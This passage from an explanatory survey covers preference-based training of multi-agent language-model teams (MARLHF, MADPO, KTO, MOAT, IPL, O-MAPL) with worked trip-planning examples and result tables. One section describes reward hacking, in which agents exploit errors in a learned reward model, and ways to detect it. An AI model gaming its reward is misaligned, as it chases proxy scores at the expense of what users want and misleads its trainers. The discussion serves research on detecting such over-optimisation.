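$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i\big(a^{(g)}_{i,t} \mid h^{(g)}_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

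Both agents use the same four weights. If itinerary 3 scored badly only because its hotel was in the wrong city, the update still makes its good restaurants less likely, with the same weight of −0.70. Such errors tend to average out because those restaurants also appear in itineraries with good hotels, but this takes more samples. The KL term also adds some noise, because it contains the log-ratio of the whole team, so the logistics agent's weight depends on how far the activities agent has drifted.

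After each update, the agents produce new itineraries, so every score applies to the current team. On three of their four tasks (all but trip planning), Liu and colleagues also normalised the advantages, which usually means dividing them by the group's standard deviation.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a critic, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. MARLHF uses the group average instead because a critic would have to learn from an imperfect reward model and would add its own errors. When Liu and colleagues added critics, the results were much worse on all four tasks.

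### What the separate model makes possible

A reward model can represent combinations that work only together. Suppose the logistics agent chooses between a morning and an evening train to the second city, and the activities agent chooses where to have lunch that day:

| | Lunch in first city | Lunch in second city |
|---|---:|---:|
| Morning train | 0 | 1 |
| Evening train | 1 | 0 |

Adding a score for the train to a score for the lunch cannot reproduce this table. The two good combinations would have to have the same total as the two bad ones, because each pair contains every option exactly once, but in the table the totals are 2 and 0. A reward model that takes the whole itinerary as input doesn't have this limitation.

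The agents can then learn to coordinate without seeing each other's plans. If the logistics agent picks the morning train 60% of the time, lunch in the second city earns 0.6 on average and lunch in the first only 0.4. The activities agent shifts towards the second city, which raises the average reward for the morning train, and the two agents settle on compatible plans. If both start at exactly 50%, each agent's two options earn the same on average, so learning starts only when the samples happen to favour one option.

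All this assumes that the reward model has learned the table correctly, which requires the labelled pairs to cover enough of the table's combinations. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this coverage requirement.

The reward model can also score old records. Many earlier multi-agent methods train offline, meaning the agents never act during training. These methods train a reward model on a small labelled dataset, use it to score a much larger unlabelled one, and then improve the policies by running an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the scored data.

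Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot this way from records that contained only trips between random points on a small grid. A person compared a few short clips and favoured counter-clockwise movement. The robot learned to circle the grid indefinitely, although no record contained a full circle, because the learned reward let the algorithm join pieces of different trips.

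A group of reward models can also help decide what to ask people next. Shin and colleagues trained several on the same labels and looked for pairs of plans on which the models disagreed. If a fraction $p$ of the models prefers plan A, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the models split evenly and 0.09 when nine out of ten agree, so the evenly split pair is the better one to show to a person. This way of choosing questions outperformed the others they tried.

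### Memory, time and more samples

The reward model uses extra memory, and the reinforcement learning stage needs many new attempts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model was as large as one of the agents. It had to accept up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for a trip, compared with 1,024 for a pair of summaries, because its input included both agents' histories. The table compares MARLHF with their direct method, MADPO, on decentralised teams of two.

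| Task | MARLHF: hours | MARLHF: peak memory (GB) | MADPO: hours | MADPO: peak memory (GB) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries | 15 | 75 | 7 | 50 |
| Code | 3 | 180 | 2 | 75 |
| Function calls | 10 | 540 | 9 | 425 |
| Trip planning | 15 | 160 | 11 | 85 |

The time saved ranges from more than half for summaries to a tenth for function calls. For trip planning, MARLHF used two graphics cards and MADPO used one, so the difference in computing used is greater than the difference in hours. A program labeled the trips, so none of these figures includes the time people would need to judge them.

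Adding a third agent to the function-calling team made MARLHF's results worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of fitting a reward model to longer joint histories with the same number of labels, so memory may not be the main obstacle for larger teams.

### When the agents exploit the reward model

Reward hacking can happen with a learned reward as well as a hand-written one. If the four itineraries in the worked example were equally good and their scores differed only because of errors, the update would be the same. Random errors do limited harm because they tend to cancel out across groups. But if the reward model consistently overrates itineraries with famous attractions, every update pushes the activities agent towards them. Eventually the itineraries may look unlike any that people judged, and the reward model's scores for them may mean very little.

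Researchers call this reward-model over-optimisation, and the classic measurements come from single models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the judge's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the judge's score roughly followed the curve

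$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ were three times $\beta$, the peak would come at a distance of about 7.4, and by a distance of about 20 all the improvement would be gone.

Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not produce a better model at a given distance from the starting model.

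In recent work on teams, Liu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a learned reward and with the scoring program's true reward. On the function-calling task, decentralised teams reached 22.7% correct with the learned reward and 43.8% with the true one. The learned reward clearly lost something important, but the gap doesn't show that the agents exploited it. A reward model that can't tell a good set of calls from a mediocre one would also limit the agents' performance. To check for exploitation, a trainer can plot both scores during training and see whether the learned reward keeps rising while the true score falls.

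Repeated rounds offer some protection. If the activities agent starts filling every day with famous attractions, the next batch of pairs will contain such itineraries, and an annotator who finds them tiresome can choose the other itinerary in the pair. The reward model then learns to score them lower. This works only if the other itinerary doesn't have the same fault, since otherwise neither choice corrects it.

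Good final performance doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate either. Shin and colleagues took standard benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning and replaced every reward with zero or another constant. On many of them, the resulting policies did at least as well as those trained on the true rewards. In those cases, the quality of the recorded behaviour mattered more than the reward. Any offline comparison of reward models therefore needs a constant reward as a baseline.

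### Spreading one label over turns and agents

MARLHF's reward model scores each turn separately, but the policy update adds the scores back together and gives both agents the total. Earlier two-stage methods tried to make more use of the individual parts of the reward. They come from research on games and simulated robots, where each agent chooses from a fairly small set of moves rather than writing text.

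Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, designed a reward model that learns how events depend on one another across time and across agents. It uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, which can learn how much attention to pay to each part of their input. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this model and several simpler ones with a common formula. In slightly simplified notation, a trajectory's score is

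$$S(\tau) = \sum_{t} w_t\;\text{AGG}\big(\rho_{t,1}, \dots, \rho_{t,n}\big)$$

Here $\rho_{t,i}$ is a score for what agent $i$ saw and did at step $t$, AGG combines the agents' scores, and $w_t$ is the step's weight. The simplest version averages over agents and weights every step equally. Zhu and colleagues' model uses a transformer to combine the agents' scores and also learns the step weights.

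Suppose the two agents score 0.4 and 1.6 on the first draft of an itinerary, and 2.0 and 1.0 on the revision. The averages are 1.0 and 1.5, so weighting the draft and revision equally gives the itinerary a score of 1.25. If the revision usually determines which trip people choose, the model might learn weights of 0.2 and 0.8 instead, which give 1.4.

The labels still apply only to whole trajectories, so they don't directly show whether the model has divided the reward correctly. Zhu and colleagues report that their learned reward closely resembled one written by experts. But Kou and colleagues plotted the model's predictions against the true reward for one battle from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit of a small army, and concluded that the model failed to recover the true reward. Their evidence is limited because they were proposing a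 rival method and the plot covers only one battle, but it shows that the model's accuracy on one task may not carry over to another.

Kang, Lee and Yun (2024) instead collected more information in *DPM*, using labels that compare whole trajectories and also individual agents' contributions within a trajectory. A language model supplied the preferences, which avoided the cost of asking people. They report large improvements over other methods on the StarCraft benchmark.

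The number of extra judgments grows quickly. According to Kou and colleagues, the method needs

$$2T\binom{n}{2}$$

comparisons between agents for each pair of trajectories with $T$ steps and $n$ agents. Two agents planning a trip over two turns would need four. Ten agents acting for 100 steps would need 9,000. An annotator who ranks all ten agents at once supplies 45 comparisons, but that still leaves 200 rankings for a single pair of trajectories. The language model that does the ranking also needs a detailed written description of each environment.

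Comparing agents with each other makes more sense when they fight a battle than when they plan a trip. Two soldiers fighting the same enemy do similar jobs, so an annotator can say which one did better. It is much less clear how to compare a hotel booking with a choice of restaurant.

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which a network models the team's preferences and produces a reward for the team and one for each agent. The method uses these rewards to give a shared critic and the individual agents different learning targets. It outperformed existing methods on StarCraft battles and on simulated robots whose body parts are controlled by different agents. Its reliance on a critic would be a drawback for language model teams if the failures that Liu and colleagues saw with critics are typical.

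## Training the agents' policies directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage with a single loss on the labelled pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived it for one model that writes one answer. Liu and colleagues extended it to teams as multi-agent direct preference optimization (MADPO).

### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

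The derivation starts from the same KL-penalised objective as two-stage training, written here for a single answer $y$ to a request $x$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[R(x,y) - \eta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the trainer already knows the reward. Take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each answer by $e^{R/\eta}$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

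$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\eta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\eta}$$

Solving this for $R$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \eta\log Z(x) - \eta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

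Suppose only two itineraries are possible, A with a reward of 1.8 and B with a reward of 1.0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. With $\eta = 1$, the best policy picks A 69% of the time, which is also how often people would prefer A under the Bradley-Terry model. With a weaker penalty, $\eta = 0.1$, the best policy makes A $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ times as likely as B and picks it 99.97% of the time, even though people's preference for A is still mild.

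Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real task, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms, however, expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$R(x,y) = \eta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \eta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so their rewards contain the same term $\eta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in the difference. In the example with $\eta = 0.1$, the log-ratios are 0.69 for A and −7.31 for B. Their difference is 8, and multiplying it by 0.1 recovers the original reward gap of 0.8.

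The trainer doesn't know $\pi^*$ either, so the last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and adjusts it until it predicts the observed choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\eta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio from the previous equation with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The quantity $\eta\rho_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function equals some implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the request. Such a term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so writing rewards this way loses no generality.

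Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted more heavily the more the implicit reward favors the rejected answer, and Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than two-stage training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

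The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Log-ratios of 2 and −2 give the same loss as −3 and −7, but in the second case the preferred answer is about 20 times less likely than under the reference policy. Training can therefore make both answers less likely and shift probability to text that nobody has judged.

### The same loss for a team

MADPO collects preference pairs in the same way as MARLHF, then trains the agents directly on them, with no new attempts until the next round. It also reduces the weight of old pairs faster, multiplying it by 0.2 each round, while MARLHF multiplies it by 0.8. MARLHF did better than MADPO on most of Liu and colleagues' tasks.

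The team's loss replaces the answer with the whole trajectory. In a decentralised team, the log-probability of a trajectory is a sum over agents and turns, so the gap between winner and loser splits into one margin per agent:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(a^w_{i,t} \mid h^w_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a^w_{i,t} \mid h^w_{i,t})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(a^l_{i,t} \mid h^l_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a^l_{i,t} \mid h^l_{i,t})}\right], \qquad \Delta = \sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i$$

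The loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(\eta\Delta)]$. Only $\Delta_i$ depends on agent $i$'s parameters, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{MADPO}} = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\eta\Delta)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\Delta_i\big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-\eta\Delta)$ contains the margin of the whole team, and every agent uses the same one.

Suppose agent 1, the logistics agent, has a margin of +6 and agent 2, the activities agent, has a margin of −2. Compared with the reference policy, the logistics agent has moved towards its half of the winning itinerary, and the activities agent towards its half of the losing one. The team margin is 6 − 2 = 4. With $\eta = 0.1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.513$ and the shared weight is $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.401$. Before training, when every margin is zero, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5.

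If each agent trained separately on the same label, the weights would be 0.354 for agent 1 and 0.550 for agent 2. Sharing one weight therefore weakens the correction for the agent that has moved the wrong way. In an extreme case where agent 1's margin reached 60, the shared weight would drop to 0.003, and agent 2 would learn almost nothing more from this pair even though its own margin was still −2.

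Like MARLHF, MADPO trains both agents towards their half of the winning itinerary, even if one of those halves was worse than the corresponding half of the losing itinerary. If A won only because B's hotel was in the wrong city, the activities agent still learns to avoid B's better restaurants. MARLHF keeps sampling new itineraries, which helps such errors average out, but MADPO has only the pairs in its buffer, so a coincidence like this can affect it more.

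### What a decentralised team cannot express

Liu and colleagues' derivation assumes that the policies can produce any probability distribution over full histories. This is a reasonable idealisation for a single model writing one answer, since it can in principle give any probability to any text, but it is much less reasonable for a team.

The agents don't control everything in their history, such as the traveller's reply to the first draft. But the ideal distribution in the derivation gives extra probability to histories in which that reply happened to be helpful. If itinerary A won partly because of a lucky reply, the loss attributes that luck to the agents' own words. The problem disappears when users and tools respond predictably.

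The assumption also fails within a single turn when the team is decentralised. Suppose the logistics agent books a hotel in Porto or Lisbon, and the activities agent books restaurants in one of those cities. Neither agent sees the other's choice. The traveller likes both cities equally and only wants the hotel and restaurants to be in the same city.

For agents that act independently, the implicit reward is a sum of one term per agent:

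$$\hat R(a_1, a_2) = f_1(a_1) + f_2(a_2), \qquad f_i(a_i) = \eta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a_i)}$$

This sum cannot express the rule "both in Porto or both in Lisbon", just as the separate scores for trains and lunches in the previous section could not. If the hotel is in Porto, the rule requires $f_2(\text{Porto}) > f_2(\text{Lisbon})$, and if it is in Lisbon, the rule requires the opposite. A separate reward model that takes the whole itinerary as input can express the rule.

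The effect on training follows from the same equations. Write $u = f_1(\text{Porto}) - f_1(\text{Lisbon})$ and $v = f_2(\text{Porto}) - f_2(\text{Lisbon})$, and suppose the data contain each of these comparisons equally often:

| Preferred (hotel, restaurants) | Rejected (hotel, restaurants) | Gap in implicit reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Porto, Porto | Porto, Lisbon | $v$ |
| Lisbon, Lisbon | Lisbon, Porto | $-v$ |
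| Porto, Porto | Lisbon, Porto | $u$ |
| Lisbon, Lisbon | Porto, Lisbon | $-u$ |

The total loss is $-\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-u) - \log\sigma(v) - \log\sigma(-v)$, which is smallest at $u = v = 0$, where the agents follow the reference policy. Training starts there, so the gradients cancel and the agents learn nothing, although the labels are perfectly consistent. If earlier training had already led both agents to choose Porto, these pairs would move them back to the reference policy. If that policy picks each city half the time, the hotel and restaurants would then match only half the time.

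This result is derived from the equations rather than from an experiment, and it depends on the comparisons being balanced. The agents could coordinate by both always choosing Porto. Suppose each agent already picks Porto 80% of the time. Then 64% of their plans put everything in Porto and only 4% put everything in Lisbon. Among new pairs in which exactly one plan puts everything in one city, Porto therefore wins 16 times as often as Lisbon, and training on those pairs strengthens the agents' tendency to choose Porto. Collecting new pairs from the current team, as MADPO does, can thus help the team settle on one city, which a balanced archive of old comparisons cannot do.

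A single coordinator that writes both bookings avoids this limitation because it can produce the four combinations with any probabilities, including 50% for each matching plan.

### When partners change an agent's suggestions

In the trip-planning team, a program merges each agent's entries unchanged. In other teams, one agent's output is advice that its partners may reinterpret or ignore. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, model this situation as a modified-action Markov decision process. If an adviser with policy $\pi^I$ suggests $a'$ in situation $s$, and a partner with policy $\pi^C$ turns the suggestion into action $a$, the probability of $a$ is

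$$P_A(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi^I(a' \mid s)\,\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$$

DPO and several related methods provably lead to a policy that is optimal only if the partner carries out the adviser's suggestions unchanged. The proof doesn't show how much worse the adviser will do if the partner changes them, so the paper also reports an experiment.

In one of their tasks, a group looks at four cards and decides which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The adviser prompts the group to reconsider its reasoning without solving the puzzle. GPT-4o played both the adviser and the group, wrote several possible interventions at each turn, and rated them from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-rated interventions formed a preference pair. This produced 6,000 pairs, which the researchers expanded to 68,618 by swapping in other letters and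 numbers. When two human annotators checked 50 of the pairs, agreement was high (kappa = 0.92).

Nath and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter advisers in several ways and tested each in 50 conversations of ten turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the other group members. In a second version of the test, they told these partners to acknowledge the adviser's suggestion but not use it in their next action. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions and a score that gives partial credit for each card.

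| Adviser's training | Correct: ordinary partners | Correct: resistant partners | Partial credit: ordinary | Partial credit: resistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO with a reward model | 40.9 | 38.2 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 42.8 | 83.1 | 79.4 |
| FAAF | 48.5 | 52.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |

Nath and colleagues write that methods such as DPO degrade when partners modify their actions, but their results are mixed. DPO's partial-credit score fell by 3.7 points, while its share of correct solutions rose by one point, which is within the margin of error. In a second task, where a group works out the weights of coloured blocks, errors fell from 16.6% to 8.4% of the statements the group agreed on when the DPO adviser's partners were resistant.

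The best method, FAAF (Frictional Agent Alignment Framework), comes from the same research group and is also a direct method. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FAAF}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{2\beta} - (\Delta R + \Delta R')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets the target. $\Delta R$ is the gap between the two log-ratios when the model's input includes a description of the group's disagreement, and $\Delta R'$ is the gap when it doesn't. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the sum of the two gaps is 5, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. FAAF already led by 6.7 points with ordinary partners, so resistance to modified suggestions can't explain all of its advantage.

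The theorem also matters less if the labels reflect what happens after the partners respond. If a partner always moves the adviser's restaurants closer to the hotel, that partner is effectively part of the adviser's environment, and a label for the finished trip includes the effect of the move. Problems are more likely when the partner's behaviour changes after training, which happens whenever a developer replaces or retrains the partner.

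### Comparing single actions

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) trains one agent on pairs of single actions rather than whole trajectories. It builds the pairs from recordings of an expert, which may be a stronger model or a scripted program. At each step of a recording, the agent in training proposes four actions. The method discards invalid proposals and any that amount to the expert's choice, then takes the remaining proposal to which the agent gave the highest probability. The expert's action is the preferred half of the pair, and this likely mistake is the other half. The method builds each pair without a person or reward model to judge the actions, and without executing the proposed action.

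Chen and Yuille use a DPO loss with two changes. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so long actions tend to produce large gaps. To offset this, the coefficient shrinks with the length of the longer action:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)}}$$

Here $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the numbers of tokens in the expert's action and the mistake. If the longer action in a pair has 100 tokens, the pair's coefficient is a tenth of that for a pair of one-token actions. The other change adds a loss term that rewards imitating the expert, which stops training from lowering the probability of both actions. The agent also sees the same decision in several formats, so that it doesn't learn to prefer a format instead of a choice.

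The table gives their results for a 9-billion-parameter agent, averaged over three runs. The retail task, from τ-bench, is a long conversation with a simulated customer, and Mind2Web tests single steps on web pages.

| Training | Retail: tasks solved (%) | Mind2Web: correct steps (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitating the expert | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Imitation with varied formats | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| ETO (DPO on whole trajectories) | 20.9 | 56.8 |
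| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 | 64.4 |

Agentic-DPO's lead over reinforcement learning on the retail task is well within the variation between runs, so its main advantage is faster training steps. Each step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, which needs new conversations for every update. Whole-trajectory DPO's results varied widely on this task, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs.

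The method depends heavily on imitation. On StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, a 2-billion-parameter agent reached 90.9% accuracy with the full method and 72.5% without the extra imitation term. Without a round of imitation before the preference training, its accuracy was zero because it no longer wrote actions in a format the benchmark could parse.

In a team, single-action pairs would show which agent a label concerns. If two versions of a plan differ only in the hotel, the label concerns the logistics agent. But Chen and Yuille tested only single agents, and the method would need recordings of an expert team. It also treats every valid alternative to the expert's action as a mistake, which makes sense when a customer wants to return a particular item, but less sense when three hotels would do equally well. Since every pair starts from a situation in the expert's recordings, the agent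 gets no practice in situations that its own mistakes lead to.

### Learning from a thumbs-up

Some feedback doesn't come in pairs at all. A travel company may have thousands of trips with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but no two for the same request. In 2024 Ethayarajh and others proposed KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) for labels like these. It compares the log-ratio $\rho$ of an output with a baseline $z$, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. Leaving out the weights that balance good and bad labels, the losses are

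$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\eta(\rho - z)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\eta(z - \rho)\big)$$

Suppose an itinerary has a log-ratio of 2, the baseline is 1 and $\eta = 0.1$. The loss is 0.475 for a thumbs-up and 0.525 for a thumbs-down. Training raises the itinerary's probability after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down.

Ethayarajh and others split preference pairs into separate examples labeled good or bad, and reported that KTO trained on these examples matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. DEPO (dual-efficiency preference optimization, 2025) builds on KTO for agents that act over several turns. It gives good trajectories a bonus for taking fewer steps and using fewer tokens per step.

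Neither method solves the problem of shared labels. For a decentralised team, $\rho$ would again be a sum with one term per agent, so a thumbs-down given because of the hotel would also lower the probability of the restaurants.

### Training a planner to suit its partner

A trainer can also use DPO on one agent at a time and let the other agent supply the labels. In *Bridging the Capability Gap*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this for a planner, which breaks a task into subgoals, and an executor, which turns the subgoals into tool calls. Developers often train the two separately, and the planner may then write subgoals that the executor can't follow.

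Their method, MOAT, samples 15 plans for each task and measures how well each one prepares the executor to produce the correct tool calls, which the training data already contain. The measure is perplexity. If the correct calls consist of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, then for task $x$ and plan $s$

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \log P(a_j \mid a_{<j}, x, s)\right)$$

If the executor gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 after reading one plan and 0.5 after reading another, its perplexities are 1.25 and 2. The plan that gives the lowest perplexity becomes the preferred plan in a pair, and the one that gives the highest becomes the rejected plan. The planner then trains on these pairs with DPO.

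The executor then learns from the same sampled plans through supervised training. It writes tool calls for each plan, and a larger language model checks them against the known answer and corrects the faulty ones. The whole cycle runs twice.

The table compares MOAT with Lumos, which trains a planner and an executor separately. Each figure is an average over three benchmarks of mathematics, question answering and web tasks.

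| Base model | Training tasks: separate | Training tasks: joint | New tasks: separate | New tasks: joint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.1 | 44.1 | 49.6 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 60.4 |

The gains are modest but appear for every model. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain them, because the separately trained agents didn't improve consistently on a shopping benchmark after the same number of passes through the data. Most of the benefit came from training the planner. The average on two web benchmarks fell from 46.8 to 44.2 without the planner's DPO stage, but only to 46.2 without the executor's training.

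Zhu and colleagues also prove that alternating between the agents never lowers the team's expected performance, but the proof makes the strong assumption that a plan with lower perplexity always earns a higher reward. It also assumes that each round of DPO succeeds. Their own experiments give a reason to doubt the result. Performance on two benchmarks dropped when they sampled only five plans per task, perhaps because even the best of the five was sometimes poor.

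MOAT avoids the shared-label problem because each label measures how the planner's work affects a fixed partner. This requires knowing the correct tool calls in advance. A holiday has no correct list of bookings on which to measure the executor's perplexity, so a trainer would have to go back to asking people which trip they preferred.

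## Learning value functions directly from preferences

Direct value learning fits a Q-function to people's choices and derives the policy from it. The method comes from robotics and games, where an agent picks from a few dozen moves or sets the forces on a few joints.

### From a Q-function back to a reward

The soft value $V(s)$ of a situation $s$ is the total reward the team can expect from there on, minus the KL penalties it will incur, if it acts as well as possible. The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now plus the soft value of the situation that follows. "Soft" means that $V$ is a smoothed maximum over the available actions instead of the value of the single best one:

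$$V(s) = \eta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$$

Suppose there are two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1, and the reference policy picks each half the time. With a KL penalty of strength $\eta = 1$, the soft value is 1.62, between the average of 1.5 and the maximum of 2. With $\eta = 0.1$ it is 1.93, because a weak penalty lets the team take the better action almost every time. The best policy follows from the two functions:

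$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$, this policy takes the better action 73% of the time.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is known, and the algorithm works out $Q$ from the soft Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next situation and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Moving one term to the other side gives the inverse soft Bellman equation:

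$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Anyone who has the Q-function can therefore calculate the reward. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) proved in *Inverse Preference Learning* that for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so there is no need to learn both. Their method, IPL, replaces each reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the right-hand side of the inverse equation. Training then adjusts $Q$ so that the formula predicts people's choices.

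$V$ must be the value of the best policy for the current $Q$, so IPL alternates between fitting $Q$ to the labels and updating $V$. Updating $V$ needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled recordings.

The other complication is that comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two clips of equal length, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it adds 100 to every Q-value in a task that never ends. The estimates could therefore grow without limit. IPL prevents this with a penalty on the squares of the implied rewards. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score of a simulated hopping robot fell from 73.6 to 10.4, and that of a robot arm moving cans from 57.6 to 13.8.

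### How IPL compares with a reward model

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight datasets of robot recordings with real human preferences. They mainly compared it with training a reward model and then running the same reinforcement learning algorithm that IPL builds on. IPL scored higher on two datasets, up to three points lower on four, and much lower on the other two (74.5 against 103.0, and 59.9 against 68.8). Its scores varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 points against 8.2.

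An earlier implementation of the reward-model method scored only 11.6 on the hopping task. Hejna and Sadigh raised the score to 70.2, close to IPL's 73.6, by carefully tuning the reward model and adding data augmentation. If they had compared IPL with the earlier implementation, removing the reward model would have appeared to improve the score by 62 points instead of 3.4.

IPL didn't clearly reduce the number of labels needed either. In a simulated button-pressing task with scripted labels, it scored 53.3 with 500 comparisons, while the reward-model method scored 66.0. With 4,000 comparisons, IPL scored 90.2 and the reward-model method 78.3. A drawer-opening task showed a similar but smaller reversal, but the other three tasks did not. Hejna and Sadigh also acknowledge that training can be less stable than with a fixed reward, because the policy and the implied reward change at the same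 time.

IPL removes the reward model but still assumes that a person's choice depends on a sum of rewards for single steps. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) doubt this assumption, because people may focus on one part of a clip and ignore the rest. For example, a traveller might reject any trip with a filthy hotel, however good the restaurants are. They instead train a network to predict which of two whole clips a person will prefer, then move the policy's actions closer to those in the preferred clip than to those in the other. They report that this method matched or beat existing ones on robot tasks with human labels.

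### Building a team's Q-function from local ones

*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) extended IPL to decentralised teams that learn from recordings. A single Q-function for the whole team would have to cover every combination of actions. In one of the paper's StarCraft battles, 20 units each have 26 possible actions, which makes about $2 \times 10^{28}$ combinations.

O-MAPL therefore gives each agent a local Q-function $q_i(o_i, a_i)$ and a local value $v_i(o_i)$, which depend only on what that agent observes and does. A mixing network adds them up with non-negative weights:

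$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(o_i, a_i) + b, \qquad V_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w'_i\, v_i(o_i) + b'$$

The mixing network uses everyone's observations, but the trainer needs it only during training. Afterwards each agent acts alone.

Take a team of two with all weights equal to 0.5 and no constant terms. The agents' local Q-values for the actions they took are 2.0 and 1.0, so $Q_{\text{tot}} = 1.5$. Their local values in the next situation are 1.0 and 0.6, so $V_{\text{tot}} = 0.8$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the implied reward is

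$$r = 1.5 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.78$$

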